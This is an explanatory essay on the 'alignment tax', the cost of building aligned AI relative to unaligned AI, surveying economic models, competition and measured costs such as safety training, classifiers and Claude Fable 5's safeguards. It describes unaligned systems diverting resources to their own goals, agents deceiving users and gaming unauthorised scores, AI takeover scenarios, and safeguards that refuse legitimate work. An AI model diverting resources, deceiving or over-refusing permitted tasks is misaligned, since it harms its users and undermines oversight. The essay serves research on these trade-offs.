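# What it costs aligned AI to compete with unaligned AI, and what could offset the cost

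## Why competition matters for aligned AI

An aligned AI system acts as its users would want, so they keep control of the money, resources and influence it gains. An unaligned system works at least partly toward goals its users do not share. Building an aligned system may take more time, money or computing power than building an unaligned one, and the result may be less capable. Researchers call these disadvantages relative to the best unaligned system the alignment tax. Opinions on its size range from zero, or even a small benefit, to a disadvantage so large that aligned systems would fall out of use. The size matters because the people, companies and states that use AI compete with one another, and those that accept the tax may fall behind those that do not.

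Alignment in this sense depends on what a system is trying to do. A system that books the wrong train because it misread its user's diary has made a mistake but is still aligned. Writers differ over whose wishes should count. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) defines alignment by the developer's intentions, since companies that offer chatbots to the public limit what the chatbots will do for users. The difference usually matters little to the question of cost, because a company that sells an AI system generally wants it to help its users.

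An alignment method protects people only to the extent that they use it. If a fully aligned system cost fifty times as much to run as an ordinary one, a few cautious customers might buy it while factories and trading desks kept using ordinary systems. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, described where this could lead in an interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP. He imagined 10 billion humans living alongside 100 billion AI systems of roughly human ability. Someone who distrusts those systems has no obvious way to opt out, because nothing else does the work nearly as cheaply. If the systems turn out to be unaligned, they also outnumber the people who would want to take the work back.

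Unaligned systems would still look useful to buyers. Christiano compared them to an employee who cares only about good performance reviews. Such an employee can do years of valuable work, because good work is usually the easiest way to get a good review. If the employee cheats, the employer can judge results over a longer period, which stops the cheating but doesn't change what the employee wants. A buyer comparing an aligned system with an unaligned one may therefore find both useful and see little in their daily behaviour to justify paying more for the aligned one.

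### Competitive pressure

In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Christiano said that competition among AI developers was, in a sense, "the only reason there's a problem". He meant competition for resources as well as arms races. If property were perfectly secure, he argued, a person with some land and savings could ignore the race and adopt AI slowly and carefully. But most resources, above all those in space, have no owner yet, and faster technological progress brings a larger share of them. A country ten years ahead of another in technology would probably expand into space first, leaving the other with a smaller share even if the two never fought.

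He then qualified the claim. Most people want nicer things next year, and many would put AI to work as soon as it was practical even without rivals. He guessed that without competition the problem might be "a third as large". That guess conflicts with the phrase "only reason", but it better expresses his view that competition accounts for most of the problem and that impatience would still cause a good part of it without competition.

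People inside the industry describe the same pressure. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement on the prospect that AI will soon automate AI research. It describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". Industry insiders told Madison Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that the race for supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with the push for safety. These people know the pressure first-hand, but they also have some interest in stressing it, since it gives companies an excuse for not slowing down.

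### Measuring efficiency and safety

In *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, an essay on the website Arbital, Christiano describes the trade-off in terms that allow some arithmetic. He calls a system, which can include people as well as machines, efficient if it is as cheap and effective at its tasks as any other system people could build with the available technology. As AI becomes cheaper relative to human labour, each hour of human involvement adds more to a system's relative cost, and in the long run a system must need almost no human labour to be efficient. An arrangement in which a person checks every decision might therefore be competitive in one decade but far too expensive to compete in the next.

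In the essay, "safe" means the same as "aligned" in the opening definition. A safe system applies its efforts the way its users would want, and if it acquires resources or influence, its users keep effective control over most of them.

He offers a crude measure for each property. He measures efficiency as the system's cost divided by the cost of the most efficient system for that task. Inverting this ratio gives efficiency as a percentage. If the best available system does a job for $100 and an aligned one does it for $125, the aligned system has an efficiency of 80%. The alignment tax, written τ, is the missing 20%, so efficiency is 1 − τ. He measures safety as the expected fraction of the system's output that the user captures, with the rest going to other ends.

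In the simple model that combines these measures, output is proportional to efficiency. With efficiency *e* and safety *s*, the user receives *e* × *s*, and the remaining *e* × (1 − *s*) goes to the system's other goals. Christiano has in mind AI systems with goals tied to their tasks. These goals make the systems useful but match the user's aims imperfectly, so a system may do the job and also divert some resources in ways the user would not endorse.

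The situation resembles the principal-agent problem in economics, in which one party (the principal) tries to get another (the agent) to act in the principal's interest and only partly succeeds. For example, an owner who hires a manager can often increase output by giving the manager a larger share of the profit, but the owner then keeps a smaller share. Christiano thinks the comparison helps build intuition but warns against relying on it.

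### The user's private choice

Suppose a user must choose between two AI systems. The aligned one is 80% efficient, so it produces 80 units where the best system would produce 100, and the user keeps them all. The unaligned one is 100% efficient but diverts 10% of its output, so the user gets 90 units. A user who considers only the return will choose the unaligned system, and the diverted 10 units will accumulate outside the user's control.

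An aligned system with tax τ yields 1 − τ, and a fully efficient unaligned system that diverts a fraction *d* yields 1 − *d*. A self-interested user therefore prefers the unaligned system whenever *d* is smaller than τ. If engineers cut the tax in the example from 20% to 5%, the same user would get 95 from the aligned system and would choose it without moral persuasion or a legal requirement.

In a single round, choosing the unaligned system does not look harmful even to humanity as a whole. A thousand users who all choose it keep 90,000 units between them, compared with 80,000 if they all choose the aligned one. Over time, however, the human share of influence shrinks, because the 10,000 diverted units can also earn a return and resources that people invest in unaligned systems compound faster than the rest. A user who stays with the aligned system has 80 units to reinvest while neighbours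 who chose the unaligned one have 90, so that user falls behind them as well as the unaligned systems.

Christiano lists motives besides return for using an efficient but unaligned system. Some users may share the values the system pursues, or may value the spread of intelligence or complexity for its own sake. Others may take a subsidy from someone who holds these values. A lower alignment tax would do little to sway the first group, and would sway the second only if the saving exceeded the subsidy.

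Markets can also discourage AI agents from diverting computing capacity away from useful work. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which firms give computing capacity to AI agents, and each agent divides it between useful work and an unauthorised task that raises a score of no value to the owner. When agents divert more capacity, firms' demand for labour falls, which lowers wages and makes each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable. The agents give some weight to the firm's profit, so the higher profit discourages further diversion.

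Pinter then adds a loss that hits all firms at once and becomes more likely as total diversion rises. One firm's diversion barely changes the odds, so each owner takes them as given and ignores the harm to everyone else. The prospect of the loss also makes useful work less rewarding relative to the score, so prices do less to restrain diversion. In one worked example, where the loss destroys 99% of output, the same economy is consistent with agents diverting either about 3% or about 87% of capacity.

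To get a sense of scale, Pinter asked several commercial AI models for plausible values. Their central answers imply that agents divert between 1% and 6.6% of capacity, with a probability of common loss between 0.1% and 1.3%. Nobody measured these quantities, and the low diversion is largely an input the AI models supplied. Still, if agents did divert about 6.6%, an aligned system with a 7% tax would lose every buyer who cared only about return.

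*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel, Roth and colleagues, 2025) makes a more hopeful argument. It considers a user who consults many AI models, each misaligned in a different way. If every developer tries to match the user's goals but gets them wrong differently, the errors tend to offset one another, and under suitable conditions the user can get the full benefit of one perfectly aligned model. The more varied the models are, the weaker the assumption this result needs. The argument is less reassuring if the models share a fault, for instance because their developers all reward them for pleasing the people who rate their answers.

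### What a share of output leaves out

Christiano notes that many futurists expect safety to be very close to 0 or 1, meaning that a system either leaves its users in control or takes everything. The model can represent this by treating the 10% in the example as a probability. The user then has a one in ten chance of losing all 100 units, and still keeps 90 on average. But the average is most useful to someone who can repeat the bet many times with independent results. If a thousand users run copies of the same system, they may all lose at once, and they may have no chance to recover. A cautious user could reasonably refuse the bet even if it looks good on average.

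Some harms also fall outside the division of output. An unaligned system could break into a hospital's computers while diverting almost nothing from its own owner. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley" that results from such harms to third parties. A developer will not release a system so unreliable that it would probably ruin the developer, and a system that is almost certainly safe does little harm. Releasing a system between these extremes benefits the developer but harms society.

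Suppose releasing an AI system is worth 10 to its developer and 10 to society as a whole, but an accident would cause a loss of 50 to the developer and 1,000 to society. The developer gains from release if the chance of an accident is below 20%, while society gains only if it is below 1%. In the valley between 1% and 20%, the developer would release a system that leaves society worse off. Research that lowered the chance of an accident from 30% to 5% would therefore harm society, because the developer would now release the system. Partial alignment can therefore be worse than none, even when it costs little.

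Christiano's measure of safety also does not account for users with bad aims, so a system that faithfully serves a tyrant scores 100%. Korinek and Balwit, in a paper for the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, separate direct alignment, which concerns the goals of the system's operator, from social alignment, which also counts the effects on everyone else. The alignment tax usually refers to what an operator gives up for direct alignment. Social alignment may require the operator to give up more, since it can rule out gains that come at other people's expense.

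Christiano concedes that many unsafe systems may not fit his model and advises against drawing conclusions that depend heavily on its details. The direction of the private incentive does not depend on those details, because users bear the whole alignment tax but only part of the harm that unaligned systems do.

### Technical and social solutions

The essay divides possible remedies into technical and social ones. A technical solution narrows the efficiency gap between aligned and unaligned systems. If engineers closed the gap completely, the most serious concerns would go away however badly society coordinated, because nobody would gain efficiency by choosing an unaligned system. A social solution keeps people from using unaligned systems even though these are more efficient, and if it worked perfectly, the size of the gap would not matter.

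Christiano expects neither to be perfect, but thinks strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. The social solutions he lists include informal preferences among researchers for working on safe systems, agreements between states to restrict unsafe AI or seize the resources it controls, and a single careful project so far ahead of its rivals that it can tolerate inefficiency. He is sceptical of most of these, particularly the severe controls that a very large gap would require.

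Better engineering makes a political agreement easier to achieve as well as less necessary. As the efficiency gap between aligned and unaligned AI widens, the reward for breaking an agreement rises, the time for reaching one shrinks, and fewer defectors are enough to defeat it. This is why Christiano would have researchers aim for a good technical solution, at perhaps 90% efficiency, rather than hold out for a perfect one.

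In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines a solution that does not require "fully competitive safety", meaning the ability to keep pace with extremely incautious actors. He also leaves open the option of giving up some of the benefits of AI for safety instead of solving the problem. His definition sensibly describes what engineers must achieve if the world can restrain its least careful actors. Otherwise, an aligned system has to survive alongside the systems those actors build.

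The gap between those two worlds depends on how large the alignment tax is, now and as AI systems become more capable. It also depends on what could offset the tax, whether that is a lead over rivals, the advantages of operating at scale, or an agreement among developers and states to bear it together.

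## What the alignment tax consists of

LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a wiki entry on a forum where many alignment researchers publish, includes developers' time, computing power and lost performance in the tax, as well as money. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to a 2019 talk in which Christiano credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk.

If there is no tax, a user who only wants the work done has no reason to choose an unaligned system. *What is an alignment tax?* describes the opposite extreme, in which an aligned system would take forever to develop, need infinite computing power or be useless, so people would have to choose between unaligned AI and no AI. According to LessWrong's entry, the real tax will probably fall between these extremes.

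Writers state the size of the tax on two scales that are easy to confuse. One is the share of productivity lost, τ, which runs from 0 to 100%, and the other is extra cost, *x*, which has no upper limit. They are related by τ = *x* / (1 + *x*). A system that costs 10% more than the best unaligned one therefore has a τ of about 9%, one that costs twice as much (100% extra) has 50%, and one that costs eleven times as much (1,000% extra) has about 91%.

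### Whether the tax can be negative

Some researchers think that aligning a system can make it better at its job, which would make the tax negative. A language model trained only to predict text is awkward to use because it tends to continue a question instead of answering it. Developers usually train it further on human ratings of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *The case for a negative alignment tax* points out that all the leading labs adopted RLHF, probably more because it made their models much more useful than because they were concerned about catastrophe.

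A reader objected in the comments that the same training could reward helpfulness alone. The reader argued that a lab telling its raters to ignore harm would probably lose no capability and might gain some, so the tax still could not fall below zero. The writers replied that some methods inherently improve safety and capability together, and that RLHF was the best example.

They disagree mostly about the baseline. An assistant trained with RLHF is clearly more useful than a raw pretrained model for most purposes, so the tax is negative by that comparison. But the assistant competes with other assistants, whose developers can copy the training that makes a model useful and leave out the training that makes it safe. Compared with the best unaligned system, the tax is negative only if nobody can separate these two kinds of training.

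Another commenter pointed to the difference in difficulty between building the nearest safe AI that could transform society and building the nearest dangerous one. Alignment research could make today's products better without narrowing that difference.

Published measurements depend on the baseline too. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) takes a pretrained model's score on a set of general tests and subtracts its score after safety training, so zero means no loss. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) counts how often an unaligned model gives a more helpful answer than a safety-trained one. If judges have to pick a winner, two equally helpful models each win half the time, so 50% means no loss. The paper then subtracts the English figure from another language's figure to see whether speakers of that language give up more helpfulness than English speakers.

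### The parts of the tax

Developers first pay for research and training. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, lists the main expenses as software for RLHF, people to label data, computing power and researchers' effort. He roughly guessed that InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3. Most of that work would have been the same for a model ten times larger, so the share could fall as models grow, but he thought a more expensive model would justify a larger alignment team.

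Whether such spending ever stops depends on the problem. *Safety tax functions*, by Owen Cotton-Barratt, contrasts problems that engineers can solve once, such as by constructing buildings from fire-resistant materials, with problems like computer security, where advances in the technology keep giving attackers new openings. He measures the tax as the ratio of total spending on safety to total spending on capability, so a 10% tax means ten cents on safety for every dollar on capability. The ratio can vary with how capable the technology is. He expects the required tax to typically rise to a peak, then settle at a lower level indefinitely. A company that could afford the long-run level might therefore still be unable to afford the peak.

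*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) counts complexity as part of the tax, alongside lost capability, because some methods are cheap to run but awkward to adopt. Its method adds synthetic text to a model's training data, which requires no new algorithm and fits the way developers already train models.

Other costs recur every time someone uses the system. If an aligned model is less accurate, its owner can have it attempt each task several times and keep the best result. Leike proposes measuring lost performance by the extra computation the aligned model needs to match the unaligned one. Attempting every task twice is a 100% tax. He gives a figure of 40% for attempting a tenth of all tasks four times, but he seems to count all four attempts, and the three extra ones add only 30%. Checks on behaviour also use computation, so an agent that works out the ethical consequences of each action before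 taking it will be slightly slower than one that considers only whether the action will succeed.

Christiano observed that human review makes up a larger share of the total cost as AI gets cheaper. If a job takes $10 of computing power and a person spends $1 worth of time checking the result, the system is 91% as efficient as it would be without review. If the computing cost falls to $1 and the check still costs $1, efficiency drops to 50%. Review also delays decisions, and in trading or in defending a computer network, a correct decision that arrives an hour late may be worthless.

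A developer may also leave abilities out of a system or have it decline some tasks. Leike gives the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, whose conservative safeguards hindered some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safeguards and won more users, though he notes that the products differed in other ways. Extra computation does little to offset this loss, since a model that declines a task will often decline it again on the next attempt.

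The aligned system may also be ready later. Aligning GPT-3, from collecting prompts to human evaluation, took OpenAI about nine months. By the time Leike wrote, reusing existing code and data had cut this to about three months. He warned that the saving would not carry over to much more capable models, because people will struggle to judge the models' work on hard tasks and developers will need new training methods.

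Yudkowsky had proposed a much larger figure in 2017 for far more powerful systems. *Aligning adds time* compares two projects to build a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability. One hurries but keeps a better than 25% chance of success, while the other cuts every corner. Given the same ideas and similar computing power, the careful project would take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. It would need at least three years if the reckless project needed two, and at least twelve if the reckless project needed ten. Yudkowsky offered this as a proposition for readers to vote on, and it is a judgement that isn't based on measurements.

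### Which costs decide the outcome

How much each part of the alignment tax matters depends on the contest. In *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo calls a system performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it is about as cheap to build and run, and date-competitive if it is ready about as soon.

Leike's division into performance, development and time-to-deployment taxes resembles Kokotajlo's list but draws the boundaries differently. Kokotajlo's cost category covers both building and running a system, while Leike's development tax covers only building it. Leike counts extra running costs under the performance tax because he converts lost performance into computation. He measures delay from when a pretrained model exists, whereas Kokotajlo's date category also includes the wait for a wholly different approach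 to AI that would be safe but would take another decade to arrive. Leike's list is more useful for a company's accounting, and Kokotajlo's is more useful for asking who ends up in control.

Kokotajlo sketches three futures, without claiming that they are the most likely. In one, a single project's system rapidly becomes both better and cheaper, until the project has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that rivals can no longer stop it from getting its way. The outcome depends almost entirely on when each project finishes, so a rival that finishes 100 days later loses even if its system costs half as much and can do twice as much.

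In a gradual economic takeover, billions of AI agents come to dominate the world economy over several decades, and nobody holds most of the power. The most popular designs shape the future, so price and performance determine which designs win out, and a few months' delay hardly matters. In a long political struggle, powerful factions spend almost a decade on propaganda, alliances and manoeuvres that mostly stop short of open war. A poorer faction with better strategy can win, so the quality of its AI advisers matters far more than their price.

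A safety method that works well in one of these futures may fail in another. Kokotajlo guessed that training advanced systems to have human values would take a long time to get right but would then add little to the price and barely reduce performance, which suits a gradual takeover. He also considered iterated distillation and amplification, which trains AI to imitate people and then builds up its abilities in stages. This method might be ready sooner, but the resulting system would be more expensive and less capable. A project surging ahead could accept those drawbacks if the system was good enough to start the surge and investors covered the extra cost. A system designed to avoid large effects on the world might be a good worker in a gradual takeover but a useless adviser to a head of state.

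Kokotajlo also worried that unaligned systems would gain an advantage by disregarding some ethical limits. In a long competition over price and performance, even a small advantage has time to affect the outcome, but a very fast race may leave too little time to align any system. He suggested that a moderately urgent race might be the best hope.

How large a tax is acceptable also depends on what the system is used for. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive for a commercial language model, since customers can easily switch to a cheaper one. For AI that does alignment research, he thought a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable, because the system isn't competing in a market. If the research would otherwise cost 1% as much as developing a new model, a 1,000% tax raises that only to 11%. This calculation fails if each generation of models passes a high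 tax on to the next, because the taxes then compound. Delay is a serious problem even in research, because developers would need to slow down or pause if alignment work fell behind capabilities.

### One burden in three units

In a hypothetical example, the unaligned version of a company's coding assistant solves 75% of the problems in a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, and the aligned version solves 50%. The company could release the aligned version and accept the loss of 25 points. It could instead let the assistant attempt each problem twice and keep any program that works. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, both fail a quarter of the time, so the score returns to 75% using twice the computing power. Or the company could close the gap with three more months of training.

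The same burden is therefore a loss of 25 benchmark points, 100% extra computation or a three-month delay, depending on how the company responds. Even τ is ambiguous, since it is 50% if the company compares computing power at equal scores and 33% if it compares problems solved at equal computing power.

These figures can't be converted into one another at a fixed rate. A second attempt adds 25 points for a model that succeeds half the time, but only 9 for a model that already succeeds 90% of the time, and nothing for a model that always fails for the same reason. Benchmark scores also have a ceiling. On an easier test, both versions might solve everything and score the same, though users with harder problems would still notice the difference.

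Months of delay are even harder to convert into money. A three-month delay loses the company three months of sales if rivals barely improve in that time, but if one of them releases a much better model, the aligned version may be outdated when it arrives and find few buyers. Spending more can't always shorten the delay, because some steps have to wait for others to finish. Usage also affects which remedy is cheaper. If the extra training costs $10 million and a second attempt costs one cent per problem, the training is cheaper only once users have submitted more than a billion problems.

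### Alignment costs and other safety costs

Leike counts it as a performance tax when a safety measure gets in the way of legitimate uses. Christiano's *AI alignment landscape* (2019) defines alignment more narrowly, separating the work of making AI aligned from the work of making it competent and of coping with its effects on society. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, commented that the tax applies only to the alignment part. By that standard, teaching a model to read its user's diary correctly is an ordinary cost of making a good product and not part of the tax.

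Christiano later made a similar distinction for chatbots. In *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications*, he wrote that solving alignment would let developers decide whether their systems produce sexual content or comment on politics, and that developers could make different choices. He feared that if companies used alignment methods to make extremely inoffensive chatbots, frustrated users would turn against alignment itself. Stephen Casper, in *Existential AI Safety is NOT separate from near-term applications*, agreed about the danger of a backlash but objected to separating existential safety from near-term applications.

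A developer can tell whether most costs are part of the alignment tax by asking whether it would still bear them if it were certain that the system would do what its users wanted. If so, those costs come from some other policy.

A model aligned with its user would help a burglar who asked for help. Refusing is meant to protect the burglar's victims, and a model that refuses counts as aligned under the definition that Guest and colleagues use, which is based on the developer's intentions. The business lost by refusing still results from the developer's choice of whom to serve. But if the model also refuses to help a locksmith, whom the developer wanted it to help, better control over the model would remove that loss without any change of policy.

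A filter that blocks requests for help with making pathogens is likewise a cost of preventing misuse. Perfect alignment with users would make it more necessary, because the model would help a terrorist as readily as anyone else. Some safeguards address both misuse and misalignment. Software that monitors an AI agent's actions, for example, may catch both a user planning a crime and an agent deceiving an honest user. The developer can roughly separate the two costs by asking how much monitoring it would keep if it trusted every user, and how much if it trusted the model.

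A company can lose contracts over limits on military use, like those behind Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. If the company objects to a type of weapon on principle, the lost contracts are not part of the alignment tax, because it would object just as much with a perfectly aligned model. If it refuses because it can't yet trust the model to control weapons without supervision, the loss may well be part of the tax, and would shrink as the company made the model more trustworthy.

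A system that is safe because it does not act on its own can have a large alignment tax. Suppose an AI proposes repairs to a power grid but waits for an engineer to carry them out. If the only reason for withholding direct control is uncertainty about what the AI would do with it, everything lost through slower repairs is alignment tax. This loss is easy to miss because the system may score as well as any rival on a test that asks only for proposals. If the grid's owners would want an engineer to make the final decision anyway, the slower repairs do not count as alignment tax.

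Customers have little reason to care which kind of cost they bear. A commenter on Christiano's post described how Stability AI delayed its image generator Stable Diffusion 2.0 to retrain it without sexual images. The filter apparently also removed many ordinary pictures of people, and the model became worse at drawing them. The commenter knew of someone who bought a machine with four high-end chips to train an alternative. The company lost time, performance and goodwill because of its content policy, much as it would from an alignment tax.

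Other safety policies may also leave developers less willing to give up usefulness for alignment. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer that will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, and picks the measures that provide the most safety for the usefulness lost. Real developers don't always choose so methodically, but where the model holds, a company that has already given up that much usefulness to make its chatbot inoffensive won't give up more for alignment.

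## How large the cost is in present systems

Researchers have measured costs in existing AI systems that range from below zero, where a method makes a model both better behaved and more useful, to a thousandfold increase in computing power. Nearly all these figures come from comparing a model before and after a safety measure, because nobody has a fully aligned system to compare with the best unaligned one. Several concern safeguards against malicious users, which count as alignment tax only under a definition based on the developer's intentions.

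### When a safer model is also more useful

The evidence for a zero or negative tax begins with early language models. In 2021, Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic found that simple alignment methods did not reduce the performance of their large models (*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*). In the 2022 InstructGPT paper, OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from its trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to answers from the raw GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The training lowered scores on some standard language tests, but OpenAI greatly reduced that loss by mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training.

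Measured by model size, InstructGPT's alignment tax was strongly negative, since people preferred it to a raw text predictor more than 100 times its size. But it was not compared with an assistant trained only to be useful.

*The case for a negative alignment tax* also cites a survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers, about 65% of whom disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive. That view is compatible with a positive tax.

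In a discussion of the essay in September 2024, Judd Rosenblatt, chief executive of AE Studio, suggested building agents that count other agents' goals among their own. He suspected this would make them more capable, because many social skills may depend on it. AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* compares alignment to the lightweight design of the F-16 fighter, a design that military leaders at first dismissed as naive. A constraint can turn out to be an advantage, but the F-16 example gives no reason to expect that any particular alignment method will.

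*Alignment Pretraining* provides more direct evidence. Its synthetic training text improved models' alignment with only a marginal effect on their general capabilities. According to the paper, minor changes to the method should address the loss.

A model can also be both safe and strong at reasoning. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models by how often attackers could get harmful answers from them. The three safest were all reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. But these models differ from the others in many ways, and the ranking doesn't measure how well each would have reasoned without its safety training.

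### Reasoning lost to safety training

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models before and after safety training. They trained s1.1-32B, an openly available model, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. The examples came from either DirectRefusal, which gives a short, fixed line of reasoning before each refusal, or SafeChain, which gives long chains of reasoning. They tested the models on competition mathematics, other mathematics problems and graduate-level science questions, and counted harmful answers to 1,000 new harmful questions.

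Before safety training, the model averaged 63.4% on the three reasoning tests and gave harmful answers to 60.4% of the harmful questions. Safety training with SafeChain cut harmful answers to 30.8% and the reasoning average to 56.3%. Training with DirectRefusal cut harmful answers to 0.8%, but the reasoning average fell to 32.5%, below the 40.8% the underlying model scored before reasoning training.

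This is almost entirely a performance tax, because the safety training took only about ten minutes with DirectRefusal and fifteen with SafeChain on eight high-end chips.

The size of the loss depended heavily on the model. SafeChain took only one percentage point off the science score of a second model, made by DeepSeek, but its harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suspect the loss was small because SafeChain's examples came from a related DeepSeek model and so resembled what the second model would have written anyway. A third model, LIMO32B, lost eight points on the science test after the training, and its harmful answers rose slightly.

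Some of these tests are small. The mathematics competition has 30 problems, so the fall from 40% to 30% under SafeChain is a difference of three problems. A refusal also doesn't always prevent much harm, as with one of the paper's example questions, which asks for a Spanish swear word.

Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seems unavoidable when developers train a model first to reason and then to refuse. The earlier paper introducing SafeChain reported gains on some reasoning tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of research on language model evaluation, concludes that studies of the tax measure different aspects of it and do not justify assuming a loss is unavoidable.

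Researchers have since looked for ways to train models for safety without weakening their reasoning. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several, including one that keeps safety training from changing the parameters most important for reasoning. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* restricts each training step to changes that should, to a first approximation, leave general abilities intact. *SAVeR²* (November 2026) picks training examples of moderate difficulty and rewards the model only for verifiable results.

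*SAVeR²* defines the tax as any fall in a model's reasoning below its earlier level. By that definition, a model that reasons as well as before has no tax, even if its developer could have put the same effort into improving its reasoning.

These methods probably reduce the tax without removing it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) found that a slight loss of general performance remained even after researchers applied such remedies. So crude safety training could plausibly halve a model's reasoning score, but a careful developer would probably lose less.

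### Filters around the model

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and add classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous content. Classifiers mainly increase running costs and wrongful refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested Anthropic's first version of this system, which used 23.7% more computing power than the model alone. The system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations on the Claude.ai service, or about 19 conversations.

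According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the 2026 successor adds about 1% to the computing power used and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests. Much of the reduction in computing comes from screening all traffic with a check that needs very little computing power and running a more demanding check only on what the first one flags. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports a fortyfold reduction, but relative to an intermediate design that used more computing power than the 2025 system. Relative to the 2025 system, the added computing fell from 23.7% to 1%, or about twenty-four-fold.

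Even that comparison is slightly imprecise, because Anthropic measured the new refusal rate over a month of traffic to a newer model and calculated the 1% figure for a third model. The same filter adds a smaller percentage of compute when the main model is larger. Still, these differences are far too small to explain the improvement.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's safeguards became much more intrusive when its models became more capable. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026 with classifiers that passed some requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and suspected attempts to copy the model's abilities. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and admitted that the safeguards would catch some harmless requests. The newsletter Understanding AI titled its article on the release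 *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the weaker model took over on about 8% of the tasks in its index of ten benchmarks, mostly on science questions. An average over all users doesn't show how unevenly this loss in performance affects them. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 scored 75.14% on the evaluator Vals AI's overall index when the weaker model answered the blocked questions, and 74.92% when Vals AI counted each blocked question as a failure.

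On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change lowered Fable 5's score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th. An accountant using Fable 5 would hardly have noticed the safeguards, but a chemist could have found the model useless for much of a day's work. The lower score applies to developers who use the model through Anthropic's API and don't switch on the fallback. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 would have answered the chemist's questions instead.

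On another test of long practical tasks, Agents' Last Exam, the safeguards interrupted about 35% of the tasks. On the tasks Fable 5 handled alone, it passed 22.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 23.8%. On all tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.0% and GPT-5.5 passed 24.0%. Including the interrupted tasks increased GPT-5.5's lead from one point to two, so the safeguards may account for about half of the two-point lead.

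The next version allowed a cleaner comparison. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted organisations. They are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks in fields such as physics simulation, computer-aided design and formal proof, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, results that paddo (2026) highlighted in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*. Anthropic attributed the gap to earlier, less precise cybersecurity safeguards, which had intervened on some tasks even though the benchmark isn't about cybersecurity.

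The 5.1-point gap amounts to three or four tasks. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the true gap may be larger or smaller, but Anthropic's explanation is a good reason to think the gap is real.

Safeguards can also drive customers away. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its safeguards (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). His account doesn't establish whether any lost business outweighs what buyers will pay for a trustworthy system.

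### Delay

Caution can delay a model's public release. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, its first model of this class, only to selected cyber defenders and operators of critical software because it was so capable at hacking. Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public in June, roughly two months later.

Safety probably caused a delay of at most two months. Anthropic was also short of computing capacity, which is why it planned to remove Fable 5 from ordinary subscriptions two weeks after launch, and it might have struggled to serve everyone in April anyway. It also kept some of the business during the delay, because selected organisations could use Mythos Preview.

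Anthropic could also avoid a delay by releasing a less useful model. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

At the recent pace of improvement on Terminal-Bench, the 5.1 points lost to safeguards correspond to roughly a month of progress. Fable 5 scored 42.0%, and Fable 5.1, released 12 weeks later, scored 55.8%, a gain of 13.8 points. If looser safeguards account for part of that gain, the underlying model improved more slowly and the loss corresponds to more than a month of progress.

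### Networks that people can read

The largest measured cost comes from redesigning the network. In an ordinary, dense network, nearly all connections between artificial neurons have some effect, which makes it hard to trace how the network reaches an answer. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small networks at OpenAI while forcing most connections to zero. The sparsest network kept about one connection in a thousand.

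They chose 20 simple Python programming tasks, such as deciding whether a single or double quotation mark should close a piece of text. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could do it. These parts were about one-sixteenth the size of those in dense networks that predicted text equally well. The part that matched quotation marks had 12 nodes and 9 connections, few enough for a person to follow completely.

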